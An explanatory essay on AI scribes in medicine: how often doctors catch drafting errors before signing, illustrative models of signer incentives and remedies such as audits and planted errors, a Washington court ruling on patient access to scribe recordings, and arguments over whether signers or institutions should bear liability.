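Doctors also forget what patients told them. Most of the AI scribe users surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care* saw at least 26 patients a day. A GP who leaves the notes until evening may remember that somebody denied chest pain but not which patient. Reading the draft may also change the GP's memory, as false details in a report did in Spearing and colleagues' experiment on police reports. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much worse doctors become at catching AI scribe errors the longer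 they wait to check the draft.

An omission is probably harder to notice than an invention. A doctor who reads about an examination that never happened only has to realise that the sentence is untrue, but catching a missing allergy requires remembering it unprompted and then checking that it appears nowhere in the note. Longer drafts also take more work to check. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), generated notes averaged 36.9 separate claims, compared with 19.1 in clinicians' notes.

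Repetition makes omissions even harder to spot. In the notes that Fox and colleagues prepared for their tests, 32 percent of the facts appeared in more than one place. A drug might be missing from the medication list but still appear in the plan, and a reader who sees it there may not realise the list is incomplete. Fox and colleagues found no published figures on how often people catch this kind of omission.

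Software that checks notes also has trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking an AI model to score a note against the transcript. The model scored between 79 and 94 percent at telling a note with an added or altered fact from the correct version, where guessing would give 50 percent. For notes with a missing fact, it scored between 50 and 63 percent. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the model to check.

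People may not share this imbalance. Doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but only a quarter to a third of either. In the test by Shen and colleagues, one group of residents caught 25 percent of the critical omissions and another caught 50 percent. The evidence on people is too limited to show how much harder omissions are to catch, but it gives no reason to think that signers catch most of them.

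Attention also tends to fall when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, even though more than one in five contained an error. Wachter's doctor, reading a fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones, has far less reason to stay alert than they did. Psychologists have seen the effect in simpler tasks. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

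### How many errors are left after signing

Because people may check less as drafts improve, the error rate of the drafts alone does not determine how many signed notes are wrong. Let p be the share of drafts with an important error, and d the share of those errors that the signer catches and corrects. If each faulty draft has one such error, the share of signed notes that are still wrong is

p × (1 − d).

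If 10 percent of drafts contain an error and signers catch 80 percent of the errors, 2 percent of signed notes are wrong. Suppose a better product makes errors in only 3 percent of drafts, but signers come to trust it and catch only 30 percent of the errors. Then 2.1 percent of signed notes are wrong. The figures here and in the table are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

| Drafts with an error (p) | Errors caught (d) | Wrong notes per 1,000 signed |
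|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 70 |
| 3% | 80% | 6 |
| 3% | 30% | 21 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 |

In this example, the new product leaves fewer errors than the old one as long as signers catch more than a third of the errors in its drafts. The doctors in Biro's study caught about a third. The last row shows that complacency can't cancel out a large enough improvement. Once fewer than 2 percent of the new product's drafts contain an error, it leaves fewer wrong notes than the old one even if nobody reads the drafts.

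That does not make it safe to stop reading the drafts, since a rare error can still be fatal. The remaining errors may also be worse than average. Developers and signers most easily remove mistakes that look wrong, such as a drug name replaced by words about plant care, so a larger share of those left may be believable.

A single value of d can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose 6 percent of drafts omit something important and another 4 percent include an invented statement, and signers catch 30 percent of the omissions and 70 percent of the inventions. Omissions then remain in 4.2 percent of signed notes and inventions in 1.2 percent, for a total of 5.4 percent. If the vendor halves the inventions, the total falls to 4.8 percent, but if it halves the omissions, the total falls to 3.3 percent. A hospital that chose software by its rate of invented statements could easily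 miss the more useful improvement.

To measure d, researchers must know which errors the signer missed. The dictation study by Zhou and colleagues identified them by comparing notes with the audio. For the clinically significant errors that transcriptionists had left uncorrected, d was about 49 percent. A similar study of AI scribes would also need a fixed definition of an error, because Fox and colleagues' audit of three products found that p changes greatly with the reviewer's strictness.

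### What doctors say about their own checking

Surveys are much cheaper than comparing notes with recordings, but doctors can report only the errors they noticed. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who used AI scribes. Forty-four percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their notes, and 57 percent said they corrected errors often or almost always. Most rated the errors insignificant to moderate, but 14 percent rated them significant to critical.

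The share of drafts in which a GP finds errors is the share that contain errors (p) multiplied by the share of those she catches (d). Suppose she finds errors in 20 percent of her drafts. If she catches 80 percent of the drafts with errors, 25 percent of her drafts contained one, and 5 percent of her signed notes are still wrong. If she catches only a third, 60 percent of her drafts contained one, and 40 percent of her signed notes are still wrong. She would give the same survey answer in both cases, and a GP who never read her drafts could truthfully report finding no errors.

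The GPs most often reported errors in consultations with several people present, followed by those involving complex medical histories and those in which the patient's first language was not English. This fits the software's known failures, though the reports may understate errors in languages the doctor does not speak. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, one physician assumed that the tool recorded visits in such languages accurately. Most physicians in that study described their approach as "trust but verify", though some acknowledged that they probably trusted the tool too much.

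In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 doctors, nurses and other staff at a Romanian hospital who used AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. They said they checked an average of 70 percent of the outputs line by line. Sixty-four percent had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if it had entered the record.

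The true share of outputs checked may well be lower than 70 percent, since people tend to overstate how often they do what they are supposed to. Even if the 70 percent figure is accurate, staff were not checking almost a third of the outputs line by line. Some may have sensibly read complicated summaries closely and skimmed routine letters, while others may have stopped bothering, and an average does not distinguish between them.

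People who trusted the tools more reported checking less, although the relationship was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but the effect could also run the other way, since someone who rarely checks will find few errors and may conclude that the software is reliable. Trust could then keep growing even if the drafts don't improve.

Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed 162 discussions that no researcher had prompted, from Reddit forums for clinicians. The posts linked uncorrected errors to time pressure, individual checking habits and faults in the software. But the researchers could not confirm that the writers were clinicians or that the events they described had happened, and people with very good or bad experiences are probably more likely to post.

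### Why counting edits is not enough

Hospitals and vendors can measure editing automatically, without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. Taylor and colleagues analysed a vendor's figures for the percentage of each note that physicians had changed. The hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied had similar data.

A doctor may leave a note unchanged because they read it carefully and found it correct, or because they signed it unread and missed its errors. A very small edit can also be the most important one, since changing "80 units" to "8 units" in a long note could save the patient's life.

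Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean careful checking either. Among the British GPs, 41 percent said they corrected nearly all their AI-generated notes, much more often than the error rates many of them reported would require. Some of this was probably rewording, or adding things nobody had said aloud. A doctor can rewrite the opening paragraph to sound more like herself and still miss a false allergy further down.

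Signing times can show that a doctor had no time to read a note, but not whether a doctor who did read it caught the errors. Finding that out requires comparing signed notes with the recordings before the clinic deletes the recordings, or planting errors in simulated drafts, as Biro and colleagues did.

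## What would make signers read what they sign

A hospital that compared its signed notes with the recordings might find that its doctors were missing most of the errors. Telling them to be more careful might not help, since most of them probably mean to be careful already. Reading every note takes time, and a doctor who misses an error usually faces no consequences because nobody discovers it. People who approve AI-written code face the same incentives, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats their skimming as a rational response, even among those who intend to be careful.

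### What a minute of reading is worth

Suppose reading a draft takes a minute, which costs the signer $3, and 5 percent of drafts contain an important error. Suppose also that a signer who skims catches 20 percent of these errors and one who reads catches 60 percent. Reading would then catch an additional 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.02 errors per draft, or one for every 50 drafts.

The signer's incentive to read depends on the expected sanction, which is the average cost to the signer of a missed error, including errors that never come to light. If one missed error in 200 costs the doctor $10,000 in lost earnings, penalties or higher premiums, and the others cost the doctor nothing, the average is $50. Reading a note therefore saves the signer 0.02 × $50 = $1, less than the $3 cost of reading it. But if a missed error does $400 of harm on average to everyone affected, reading the note saves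 society $8, so society is $5 worse off when the signer skips it.

In general, a signer who thinks only of personal costs will read a note if

c < p × g × s,

where c is the cost of reading, p the share of drafts with an error, g the gain in detection from reading, and s the expected sanction. Replacing s with the full harm gives the Hand formula, which courts can use to judge the same decision. In this example the signer starts reading only when the expected sanction reaches $150.

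All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the error rate.

| Drafts with an error | Reading saves the signer | Reading saves society | Result, if reading costs $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.00 | $32.00 | The signer reads, as society would want |
| 5% | $1.00 | $8.00 | The signer skips a worthwhile check |
| 1% | $0.20 | $1.60 | The signer skips a check that is not worth its cost |

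The signer's interest conflicts with society's when between about 2 and 15 percent of drafts contain an error. Real products may well fall in that range, since the physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues found potentially serious errors in about 5 percent of drafts. Fox and colleagues found confirmed errors in 31.3 percent of notes, but many of those errors would do less than $400 of harm, so their figure cannot simply replace the 5 percent.

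A minute is a fair estimate for reading a short note. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates from an average reading speed that 248 drafts, with a median length of 168 words, would take 3.1 hours to read, or 45 seconds each. Correcting a draft takes longer. *For the record*, a review of the research on AI scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

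Checking a note for 4.5 minutes at $3 a minute costs $13.50. Even if this caught every error, the last 3.5 minutes would cost $10.50 and prevent only another $8 of harm. So the example supports reading every note quickly but attentively, and spending longer on notes that are riskier than average.

A signer can also respond to a higher sanction by giving up the software. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models the same choice, with a worker who decides both how often to hand a task to AI and how thoroughly to check the result. A doctor who would need as long to check a draft as to write the note has little reason to use an AI scribe, and penalties for missed errors may lead some doctors to stop using one.

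Signers also act on what they believe the error rate to be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI model checking another model's drafts. When 30 percent of the drafts contained an error but the reviewer was told 3 percent, it looked up an average of 7.2 fewer facts per draft than when it was given the true rate, and errors got through in 22.5 percent of drafts instead of none. The experiment did not test people, but a doctor who has seen only smooth, plausible drafts could easily make the same mistake. Hospitals could correct it cheaply by measuring the error rate and telling doctors.

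As drafting software improves, signers need stronger incentives to read. If only 2 percent of drafts contained an error, reading would still be just worthwhile for society, but the expected sanction would have to reach $375 to persuade the signer to do it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a similar result by Bastani and Cachon, who showed that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that motivation doesn't give reviewers more time. If a reviewing body makes half as many mistakes per case but receives three times as many cases, it lets through 50 percent more harmful cases.

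The model leaves out conscience, which is probably a large part of why doctors read what they sign. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) points out that clinicians often feel responsible for an incident even when the organisation is at fault, and that some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. A doctor who would feel terrible about harming a patient has a higher expected sanction than any court imposes. But conscience works best when people learn about their mistakes, and most doctors never hear what became of an error they signed.

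### Time saved and visits added

Whether doctors have a minute to spare depends partly on what happens to the time the software saves. The largest study of this question is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 received access to an AI scribe. The researchers compared how working time changed for clinicians with and without access, which removes the effects of lasting differences between individuals and of trends that affected everyone.

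| Outcome | Change associated with access to an AI scribe |
|---|---|
| Time writing notes, per 8 hours of scheduled visits | 16.0 minutes less |
| All time in the electronic record, per 8 hours of scheduled visits | 13.4 minutes less |
| Time in the record outside working hours | No significant change |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more |
| Estimated revenue from visits, per clinician per month | $167 more |

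A doctor with half-hour appointments sees 16 patients in eight hours, so spending one more minute reading each note would use up the whole 16-minute saving. Clinicians who used the software in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes, but they also added about one visit a week.

None of the five organisations required clinicians to book more patients in return for the software, so the extra visits are not evidence that employers took back the time it saved. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have filled free slots, and that fuller notes may have supported higher billing codes. A hospital that did demand more visits could leave its doctors with less time for checking than they had before. The study estimates that a hospital that let clinicians keep the saved time would give up about $167 per clinician per month, a figure the researchers consider conservative. For a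 clinician with 27 visits a week, about the average among those with access to the software, that is less than $1.50 a visit.

At four of the study's five sites, clinicians chose whether to adopt the software, so adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison could not account for. The researchers also did not measure errors, or how much of the remaining time clinicians spent reading drafts. They think clinicians may have spent some of the saved time checking documentation, answering messages or reviewing test results.

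In emergency departments, AI drafts may not reduce the time that clinicians spend editing notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared notes that the same 164 clinicians wrote with and without AI. The median clinician spent 19.2 minutes actively editing an AI-assisted note and 18.4 minutes on a conventional one, a difference that chance could explain. The clinicians finished AI-assisted notes hours earlier, when they presumably remembered the patient better, which could make their checking more effective.

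Pay can also discourage checking. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments from Reddit forums for clinicians. One commenter wrote that proofreading "is disincentivized in any model that rewards productivity above everything else". Anonymous comments cannot show how common that view is, but the reasoning is sound, because a doctor whose bonus depends on the number of visits loses money by reading slowly.

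### Five remedies compared

Each remedy below changes a different part of the signer's calculation. The third column uses the example with a 5 percent error rate, in which reading costs the signer $3 and saves $1.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | The chance that someone finds a missed error | Auditing 10% of notes, at a cost to the signer of $1,000 per missed error found, raises the saving to $3 | Audits are expensive |
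| Protected review time | The cost of reading to the signer | If the employer pays for the minute, a saving of $1 is enough | Doctors may use the time for something else |
| Links from each sentence to the audio | The time a check takes | A 15-second check costs 75 cents, so it is worthwhile if it catches as many errors | An omission has no sentence to link |
| Planted errors | How often inattention has a consequence | One planted error in 20 notes, at $100 per miss, raises the saving to $3 | A planted error could stay in the record |
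| Liability for whoever sets the workload | Who pays for the harm | A hospital that bears the full $400 gains $5 per note by paying for the minute | The hospital still has to get doctors to read |

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) sets out the argument for audits in the case of scientific journals, whose reviewers may let AI write their reports. A reviewer who does this benefits only if the editor doesn't detect it, and is penalized otherwise. As AI improves, shirking becomes more attractive, so the editor needs a better chance of detecting it to deter it. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how real reviewers respond.

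The cost of audits limits how many notes a hospital can check. If an auditor needs ten minutes to compare a note with its recording, at the same $3 a minute, auditing 10 percent of notes adds $3 to the cost of every note, as much as the reading. Auditing 1 percent adds only 30 cents, but the penalty for each error found would have to be $10,000 to have the same effect. Audits would be much cheaper if AI models did most of the comparing, as they did for Fox and colleagues, though the hospital would first have to decide how strict the comparison should be.

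A fine for every missed error would also be unfair. In the example, even signers who read every note miss 40 percent of the errors, which leaves 2 percent of their notes wrong. A hospital would do better to look for doctors who miss far more errors than their colleagues, and to tell everyone else which errors they missed.

Protected time deals with the problem most directly, because the employer pays for the reading it wants. The JAMA study cannot show whether doctors would use the time to read. Protected time seems likely to work best with occasional audits, since neither time nor pressure to read is much use without the other.

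Some evidence supports making checks easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research on overreliance, in which people accept wrong AI output. Participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. In *Counting the Bandages*, even a brief check against the source helped. The AI reviewer caught 32 percent of faulty drafts after looking up one fact, 48 percent after three and all of them after nine.

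Links can mislead as well. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. A doctor who sees a link beside every sentence may assume the sentences are right and never click. Some systems also have nothing to link to. The law firm Parsons Behle, in *Using AI to Enhance Clinical Documentation*, describes a tool at the Permanente Medical Group that does not retain the audio.

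Making the doctor commit to an answer first is a more promising way to catch omissions. Green cites studies in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. An AI scribe could ask the doctor to enter the diagnosis, any new drugs and any allergies before it displays the draft, and then point out anything the draft lacks, so that the doctor wouldn't have to notice what is missing. This would take up some of the time the software saves, and the studies were about predictions, not notes.

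Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the operator they were fake. Planted errors in drafts give signers the same kind of quick feedback, which real errors rarely do. A false allergy would test a doctor better than the squirrels planted in police reports, but it could harm a patient if it stayed in the record. The software would have to remove it automatically before anyone could use the note. Or a hospital could avoid the danger by testing doctors on simulated drafts, as Biro and colleagues did.

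Making the hospital liable changes the incentives of the party that decides how many patients a doctor sees. A hospital that is liable for the full harm has a reason to choose whichever of the other four remedies works best for its doctors, and to drop those that don't work. Lawmakers would not need to know in advance which remedy works best.

### How to prove that someone read a note

Rewarding people for reading what they sign, or penalizing them for not reading it, requires some way to tell who has read it. The times in an audit trail are not conclusive, but the evidence is much stronger if the hospital also keeps the original draft and the audio.

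Keeping AI drafts, as California's SB 524 requires for police reports, can protect careful signers. Suppose an AI scribe adds a chest examination to the note of a telephone call, gets a dose wrong and omits an allergy. The doctor has the draft open for 90 seconds, deletes the examination and corrects the dose, but misses the allergy. The stored draft shows that the doctor made two corrections, and the audio shows that both were right. A court could reasonably conclude that the doctor read the note and made an honest slip. If the hospital had kept only the signed version, nobody could see the corrections, and the doctor would look no different from one who had signed without reading.

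A record of edits protects signers less when the draft was correct, because a careful reader then makes no edits. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 drafts unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent across physicians, which suggests that editing depends a good deal on personal style.

Logs can also stop before the record is signed. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, from a European health system, excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits from its analysis of editing times. The researchers could not tell whether clinicians had used those notes unchanged, discarded them, or edited them later in the main record system. A hospital that wants proof of review needs a log that tracks the text from the AI scribe to the signed record.

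A one-click attestation proves very little because doctors will click whether or not they have read the note. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a doctor did or did not read a note. If everyone clicks "I have reviewed this note", the click leaves the odds at even. But if doctors make useful corrections to 30 percent of the notes they read and 3 percent of those they only skim, finding such a correction makes it ten times as likely that the doctor read the note as not, a probability of about 91 percent. These percentages are again invented, but the reasoning applies to any kind of evidence, which is useful only if careless signers are less likely to produce it.

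Software could make an attestation more informative by asking for something that a skimming doctor is likely to get wrong. For example, it could ask which parts of the body the doctor examined, without preselecting an answer. This would take a few seconds longer and would catch one of the worst kinds of invention, examinations that never took place. But doctors would soon resent a long list of such questions and answer them mechanically.

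### Raphael v. Mantei

Audio is the best evidence of what happened at a visit, so a patient who disputes a note may want the recording. In August 2026, a trial court in Clark County, Washington, ruled in *Raphael v. Mantei* that the state's medical records law gives patients no right to it.

According to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*, Gail Renee Raphael had her last appointment with her primary care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in March, by video or telephone. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor told Raphael she was withdrawing as her physician. The clinic's AI scribe, DAX, had recorded the conversation to draft a note. Raphael asked for the recording and sought a court order to get it.

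Washington's Uniform Health Care Information Act gives patients a right to examine and copy their recorded health care information. The Act defines health care information to include information "whether oral or recorded in any form or medium". But a provider can refuse access to material that it compiled and uses solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes.

The clinic relied on the last of these, and the court agreed in its order of 7 August. In the passages AMA quotes, the court gave "administrative purpose" its ordinary meaning, "for the internal operation or use of an institution". The court found that the clinic's doctors used the recording to help them prepare a written record, so the law exempted the recording from disclosure.

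The American Medical Association, whose account presents the ruling as a win for physicians, had a stake in the result. It had joined the state's medical and hospital associations in filing a brief, which argued that recordings are temporary tools, like dictation and handwritten notes, and that only the final note contains the physician's professional judgment.

The comparison with handwritten notes is weaker than it looks, because a doctor's notes contain what the doctor chose to write down, whereas a recording contains what both people said, including things the doctor missed or would rather not have said. A recording is therefore more useful to a patient who disputes the note, but also more intrusive for everyone recorded. The word "solely" is also open to dispute. If a doctor checks a dose against the recording before treating the patient, a court might later find that the recording has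 a clinical use as well.

The decision comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, and it concerns access under one state's records law. The associations also wanted such recordings protected from disclosure in lawsuits, but the order, as AMA reports it, does not provide that protection.

The ruling could weaken checking because it makes errors harder for patients to prove, which lowers the expected sanction for missing one. Atiku and Olakotan cite research showing that patients often find serious mistakes in their notes but have few practical ways to get them corrected. But the ruling could also support checking, because a clinic that had to hand over every recording would have a strong reason to delete them immediately, and then nobody could audit the notes. Because the law also exempts quality assurance, a clinic in Washington can probably keep recordings for audits without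 giving patients a right to them. A fairer arrangement might let the patient ask an independent reviewer to compare a disputed passage with the audio.

### The case for holding the signer responsible

Who *ought* to pay when an error gets through is partly a separate question from how to get signers to read, because a rule can encourage care and still be unfair.

One practical advantage of holding the signer responsible is that a signature identifies one person, whom a patient can find without learning how the software works or who supplied its parts. If responsibility were spread over a doctor, a hospital, a vendor and the vendor's suppliers, each could blame the others, and patients might give up.

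The signer was also in the room. Unlike anyone at the vendor, the doctor knows whether the patient's feet were examined. In law and economics terms, the signer is often the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, the legal scholar most closely associated with the idea, argued that liability should generally fall on that party. A doctor can delete a false sentence in a few seconds, but the vendor could not do so without knowing what happened.

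This argument works well for an invented examination but poorly for some other errors. A doctor cannot easily catch an interpreter's mistake, or remember in the evening which of 26 patients mentioned penicillin. When a fault recurs, the vendor may well be the cheapest cost avoider, even if each error is easy to fix. A $1 million software fix spread over 10 million notes would cost 10 cents a note, far less than $3 for each reading.

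In the example, even if every signer reads, 2 percent of notes still contain a missed error. At $400 each, these errors cause an average of $8 of harm per note, as much as reading prevents. Under negligence law, signers who have taken reasonable care do not owe compensation for the remaining harm, so making them responsible does not reduce it. If the vendor cut the share of faulty drafts from 5 to 3 percent, it would fall to $4.80 per note.

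### The moral crumple zone

The best-known objection to blaming the signer comes from research on accidents with automated machines. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of such a machine to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the people behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what went wrong.

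One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and its other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters, but early press reports concentrated on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation from the design and management that led to them.

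Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine in the United Kingdom, where they fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks". They explain that clinicians are the easiest to sue because a negligence claim needs less evidence than a product claim, which requires the patient to identify a defect in opaque software. The employer is also vicariously liable, so someone can pay. They add that software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the relevant law in England and Wales.

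Their argument fits AI scribes only in part, because it is about systems that recommend a diagnosis or treatment. A doctor may be unable to tell why such a system recommends insulin, or whether it works less well for some ethnic groups. But a doctor doesn't need to understand a language model to notice that its note of a telephone call wrongly records a chest examination. The operators at Three Mile Island had to act within minutes, using bad instruments, whereas a doctor can, in principle, take as long as necessary to check a note and rewrite every word.

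The doctor often does not decide how many patients to see, which product to use or how long to keep the audio. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with an announcement by Kaiser Permanente, the largest non-profit health care provider of its kind in the United States, that its clinicians would have access to an AI scribe. An organisation that makes this decision for thousands of clinicians has more influence over the number of wrong notes than any one of them does.

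Green objects to the rules themselves. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do the checking the policies call for, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Second, the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who work with it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

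Governments usually adopt algorithms like those Green studied because they predict better than staff, who then have to correct something more accurate than themselves. But a doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note usually has more information than the software about what happened at the visit. So Green's evidence does not show that doctors cannot check notes, though it gives good reason to doubt that telling them to do so will be enough.

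### The case for making institutions pay

Green would require institutions to show by experiment that people can oversee an algorithm, and to submit the plan for public approval, before they adopt it. They would then have to keep monitoring how well people oversee it. A hospital could do the testing and monitoring without any new law. Before buying an AI scribe, it could give its own doctors simulated drafts with known errors. If the doctors caught only a third of the errors, the hospital could hardly call their review its main safeguard. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that regulators should stop carelessly placing a person in an automated process, and should decide what that person is there to do and whether the system allows it.

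Liability could give hospitals the same incentive after an error occurs. A hospital sees the errors in thousands of notes, while each doctor sees only a few. It can also change the template, the schedule or the vendor, and it receives the revenue from any extra visits. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article by the law professor Charlotte Tschider, proposes shifting liability from the people who use AI to those who create it, whose contracts now often shield them.

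One reply is that institutions already pay, since the employer is vicariously liable and a salaried doctor rarely has to compensate a patient personally. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit still harms the doctor professionally and personally, and that the developer still has no reason to improve the product beyond what makes it profitable. Lawton and colleagues add that the employer is vicariously liable only if the clinician is found to be at fault. The doctor is therefore still blamed when the hospital pays, and if the doctor was careful, the patient may get nothing.

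Another objection is that doctors would read less if someone else paid for their mistakes. The risk is real, but the signer in the example already skips the reading when the expected sanction is $50, so having someone else pay would not reduce care much. Employers can also discipline a doctor who never reads, and professional regulators can act regardless of who pays the compensation. The objection would be stronger against a rule that released signers from responsibility even for statements they knew to be false.

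A harder problem is that many patients would lose if they had to prove that a hospital's schedule caused a particular error, since a doctor with plenty of time might have missed it too. Legislatures could avoid this by making the institution pay for any harmful error in a record it issued, even if no one was careless. Hospitals would then also pay for errors that no reader could have caught, and would presumably pass some of the cost on to patients and insurers.

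Institutional liability is also less useful when the doctor owns the practice. A family physician in that position chooses the software, sets the schedule and signs the notes, so moving the loss from the signer to the employer leaves it with her. The vendor is the only other party that can make her drafts more accurate.
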